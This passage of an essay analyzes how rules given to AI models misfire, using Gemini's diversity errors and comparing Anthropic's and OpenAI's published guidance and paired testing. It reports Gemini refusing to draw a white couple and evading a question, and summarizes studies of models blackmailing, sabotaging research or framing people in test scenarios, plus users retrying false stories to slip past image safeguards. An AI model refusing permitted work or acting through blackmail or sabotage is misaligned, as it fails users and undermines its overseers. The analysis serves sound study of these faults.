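About 4.9% of sets would still contain an error, or roughly 49,000 in a million historical requests. This is a great improvement, and the check keeps most of the variety among the doctors, whereas applying the rule less often got errors below 5% only by giving up nearly all of it. But a handful of screenshots was enough to start the trouble in February 2024, and 49,000 faulty sets would provide many more than that.

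The placement of the check also matters. If the system checks each of the four images separately, and the misses are independent, each image has a 3.2% chance of being wrong (0.05 × 0.64), and the chance of at least one error in a set rises to about 12%. The total number of wrong images is the same, but they are spread over more sets, so more users see one. Checking once per request takes less computation and is less likely to embarrass the company.

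The check can also mistake an ordinary request for a historical one. "A doctor in an old stone hospital" might trigger it, so the system would add no variety and the user would get the biased default. Suppose this happens to 5% of ordinary requests, and the app receives nine million ordinary requests for people and one million historical ones. With the check, the app would produce 49,000 historical sets with an error and 450,000 ordinary sets with the biased default.

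Hardly anyone would complain about the 450,000, because a picture of four white doctors contains no mistake a user could point to. The bias shows only when somebody counts many pictures. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore hear almost only about the historical errors, and would be tempted to make the check more sensitive, which could have the effects shown in the table.

| Setting of the check | Historical sets with an error | Ordinary sets left to the default |
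|---|---|---|
| Misses 5% of historical requests, misreads 5% of ordinary ones | 49,000 | 450,000 |
| Misses 1% of historical requests, misreads 15% of ordinary ones | 9,800 | 1,350,000 |

The more sensitive setting prevents about 39,000 historical errors and sends another 900,000 ordinary requests back to the default. This is worthwhile only if one set of images with a historically inaccurate soldier does more harm than about 23 sets of identical doctors. Some people would say it does, because the soldiers are false and offensive while each set of doctors is harmless on its own. Others would reply that the doctors matter because there are so many of them.

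The figures are invented, but any real check involves a similar trade-off, and written guidance can specify which side to favor. Without an instruction such as "if you are unsure whether a request is historical, leave it alone", the balance depends on what the model happened to learn.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI write for their models

Two of Google's rivals publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both discuss how following a rule can fail to serve its purpose. The documents cover chatbots in general rather than pictures of people, so applying them to Gemini's faults takes some interpretation.

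Anthropic replaced its earlier guidance for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. The old version was a list of standalone principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist (Fortune, 2026). A principle like that has the same weakness as the diversity instruction. A model could satisfy it by refusing to draw a white family, because a refusal contains nothing obviously racist. Anthropic explained that to judge unfamiliar situations well, models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour.

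Anthropic's new document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is an essay addressed mainly to the model itself. It compares clear rules with good judgement. Rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot. They don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make a model harder to manipulate. But they can lead to poor results when followed rigidly "in circumstances where they don't actually serve their goal", as happened with Gemini's images of soldiers. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement, and they try to explain the rules they keep. In late November 2026, the web edition was still Anthropic's "final authority" on its intentions for Claude.

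Askell and colleagues argue that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something broader about itself. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. They fear the model will learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to.

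If that is right, Gemini's image and text failures may be linked. A model trained to add variety where no user wanted it, or to refuse a picture of a white couple, might learn to put avoiding criticism before answering the request. It might then avoid saying that Hitler did more harm than some memes. Nobody has tested this explanation on Gemini, and separate faults in the training could have produced the same answers.

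Askell and colleagues also want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments in it. Gemini interpreted the request for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman too liberally when it drew someone else. Four portraits of the same elderly Italian would probably be too literal a response to "a pope". Askell and colleagues also reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and treat excessive caution as a real problem, which would count against both Gemini's refusal to draw a white couple and its evasive answer about Hitler.

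OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave, and the company wrote it mainly for people rather than for the model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, and the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. The Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else.

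In this scheme, a diversity instruction would naturally be a default, and the important choice is how users can override it. OpenAI lets context alone change defaults about tone and style but requires an explicit instruction to change defaults about truthfulness and objectivity. If overriding variety required an explicit instruction, "a white couple" would do so but "a 1943 German soldier" would not. OpenAI's 2022 diversity rule had the same gap. If context were enough, the date and the army would override variety. Treating variety like tone and accuracy like truthfulness would correctly put accuracy first for the soldier.

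The two companies also use purposes differently. Askell and colleagues want Claude to understand the aims behind its guidance and ideally agree with them. OpenAI states its aims in a preamble meant to settle ambiguities, but it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, because it argues that this would leave the company deciding moral questions for everyone. OpenAI's approach gives the model less room to read a principle too broadly, while Anthropic's may work better when no rule fits. Either would exempt the soldier, but only if the model identified the case as an exception.

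OpenAI gives another reason to write rules down even when models are clever. If a model were told only to be "helpful and safe", people would have no stated boundaries to debate. An instruction to be fair to everyone in pictures has the same problem, because a critic who reads it can't tell how many women the app will show in four pictures of a doctor.

Questions like Nate Silver's need their own guidance. OpenAI makes objectivity a default, and notes that many questions have no single moral answer that everyone accepts. A neutrality rule that covered those questions but not Silver's might read: "People of every political view use this chatbot, so do not push them towards a side where reasonable people disagree. Where they do not disagree, answer plainly." This rule would have been enough for Silver's question, but it would not settle what counts as reasonable disagreement, where most of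 the real arguments about neutrality begin.

### Do reasons change what a model does?

The best evidence that giving reasons helps comes from Anthropic's work on a much more serious fault. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from misbehaving in invented situations where the model acts on its own and could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took the unethical course in 22% of these tests.

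The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining a similar temptation, totalling about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Every example showed the right action, but the misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. The researchers then made new examples in which the AI discussed its ethics and values while declining. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

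A quite different set of examples matched the result of the 85 million tokens with only three million. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, so the AI faced no dilemma of its own. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass one test.

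Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution combined with stories about AIs behaving well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions. In a separate experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. According to a summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, *Model Spec Midtraining* similarly found that models generalised better from later training when they first learned the content of their written guidance.

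It is harder to show that the reasons themselves reduced the misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1% when the team prepared the advice without having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it could also have improved the advice or the tone. Kutasov and colleagues call the responses higher in quality, which includes more than better reasons.

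Seven months later, a paper from the same company was more cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carried over to new situations better than others, and that their own direct training on similar temptations barely carried over at all. But Lindsey's remark is a good reason not to assume that a model which has learned why variety matters will apply the lesson correctly to an unfamiliar subject.

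Neither Kutasov nor Lindsey tested image generation, and the comparison with Gemini is inexact in two other ways. Most of the repairs to the diversity instruction change the text a model receives with each request, while Kutasov and colleagues changed the model by training. Also, a model that blackmails someone has given an ethical principle too little weight, whereas Gemini gave one too much. Training a model to give more weight to the reasons for a principle could correct the first fault and worsen the second, unless those reasons include the principle's limits.

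A developer could run a simple, direct experiment by giving one prompt rewriter the instruction alone, the instruction with its reason, and the instruction with a context check, then comparing the errors on a few hundred requests. The results would be better evidence about Gemini's fault than tests about blackmail.

### Testing with matched requests

A developer can test before release whether the guidance works, however it is worded. The most useful test pairs two similar requests, one where the principle should apply and one where it should not. For example, a developer could pair "a soldier" with "a German soldier in 1943", and "an ice hockey player" with "a National Hockey League player". To test refusals, the developer could pair "a Chinese couple" with "a white couple", and the app should draw both. To test neutrality, the developer could pair a question about whose tax policy did more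 harm with one about whether Hitler or a set of memes did more harm.

The app should count as passing a pair only if it handles both requests correctly. In a test of the invented rule with the pair "a doctor" and "a 1943 German soldier", the doctors would be correct if at least one of the four isn't white, and the soldiers would be correct if all four are white.

| System | Doctors correct | Soldiers correct | Average | Both correct |
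|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with no exceptions | 98% | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| No rule at all | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Rule with a context check | 93% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

The last row assumes that the check misjudges 5% of each kind of request, and the last column assumes that errors on the two requests are independent. A system that always varies people and one that never does get the same average, though they fail in opposite ways. Scoring pairs shows that neither is acceptable. It also makes it harder for a team to fix one fault by causing the other, because the pair would then fail on its other half.

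Testers need to run each request more than once. If 4.9% of historical sets contain an error, a tester needs about 60 sets to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Sixty different subjects would be better than sixty soldiers, since a check that recognises soldiers might still miss Vikings. The test requests should be ones people will foreseeably make, as Margaret Mitchell recommended.

"A pope" needs different treatment because no single set of pictures is correct. The team can write down beforehand which sets it would accept, such as any set with at least two men who could pass for past popes. If the team can't agree on that, it has found an ambiguity in its principle before a failure makes the news.

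Some of this testing requires no pictures. OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether it follows the rules. A team could give a draft of its diversity instruction to ten colleagues who hadn't worked on it and ask what it requires for each pair. A careful colleague given the original sentence would have to reply that the 1943 soldiers should vary.

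OpenAI also illustrates its rules with short examples of good and bad answers to hard prompts, chosen because they lie near a boundary. A soldier and a doctor would make a good pair of examples for the diversity instruction, but the team should then test the model on other cases. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations close to the test improved the test scores but not the model's behaviour on their separate audits, so the scores became a worse guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If a team had corrected Gemini on Vikings, popes and Founding Fathers until it passed, the app could easily still have been wrong about samurai. Testing on pairs kept out of both the instructions and the training guards against this.

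OpenAI published its own test suite with its post. The suite covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples of each, partly to check whether models interpret the rules as the company meant them. A few examples can show that a model has badly misunderstood a rule, but they are less likely to show that it follows a rule correctly in ordinary cases and absurdly in rare ones. OpenAI also uses more specialised tests.

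### When a firm rule is better

Some instructions should leave the model little room for judgement. Askell and colleagues favour a firm rule when mistakes would do great harm, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a fixed commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. All three conditions apply to sexual images of real people, and users have a strong motive to lie to get them.

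Case-by-case judgement is especially weak here because users can try repeatedly. If a model wrongly accepts only 1% of dishonest requests, a user who tries a hundred different stories has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Under a ban without exceptions, changing the story doesn't help him. He can still try to disguise what he is asking for, but the system only has to recognise what is in the picture, which is easier than deciding whether a story is true.

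Even a firm rule can come with its reason. Anthropic has a short list of things that Claude must never do, whatever the argument, and it tries to explain those too. The reason can help the model identify where the rule stops applying, but it doesn't permit exceptions. A ban on harmful images that explained its purpose would have given a model less reason to refuse to draw a fictional white couple.

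The diversity instruction could meet only one of these three conditions, the one about unreliable judgement, because the smaller rewriting model that Solana's sources described might not have judged historical context well, however good its instructions were.

For such a model, the developer could replace the list of exceptions with a list of cases where variety applies, such as present-day doctors, teachers, people walking dogs and other everyday subjects. The app would leave every other request as the user wrote it. It would show too little variety in any case the list missed, but it would never add racial variety to a request for a soldier of 1943.
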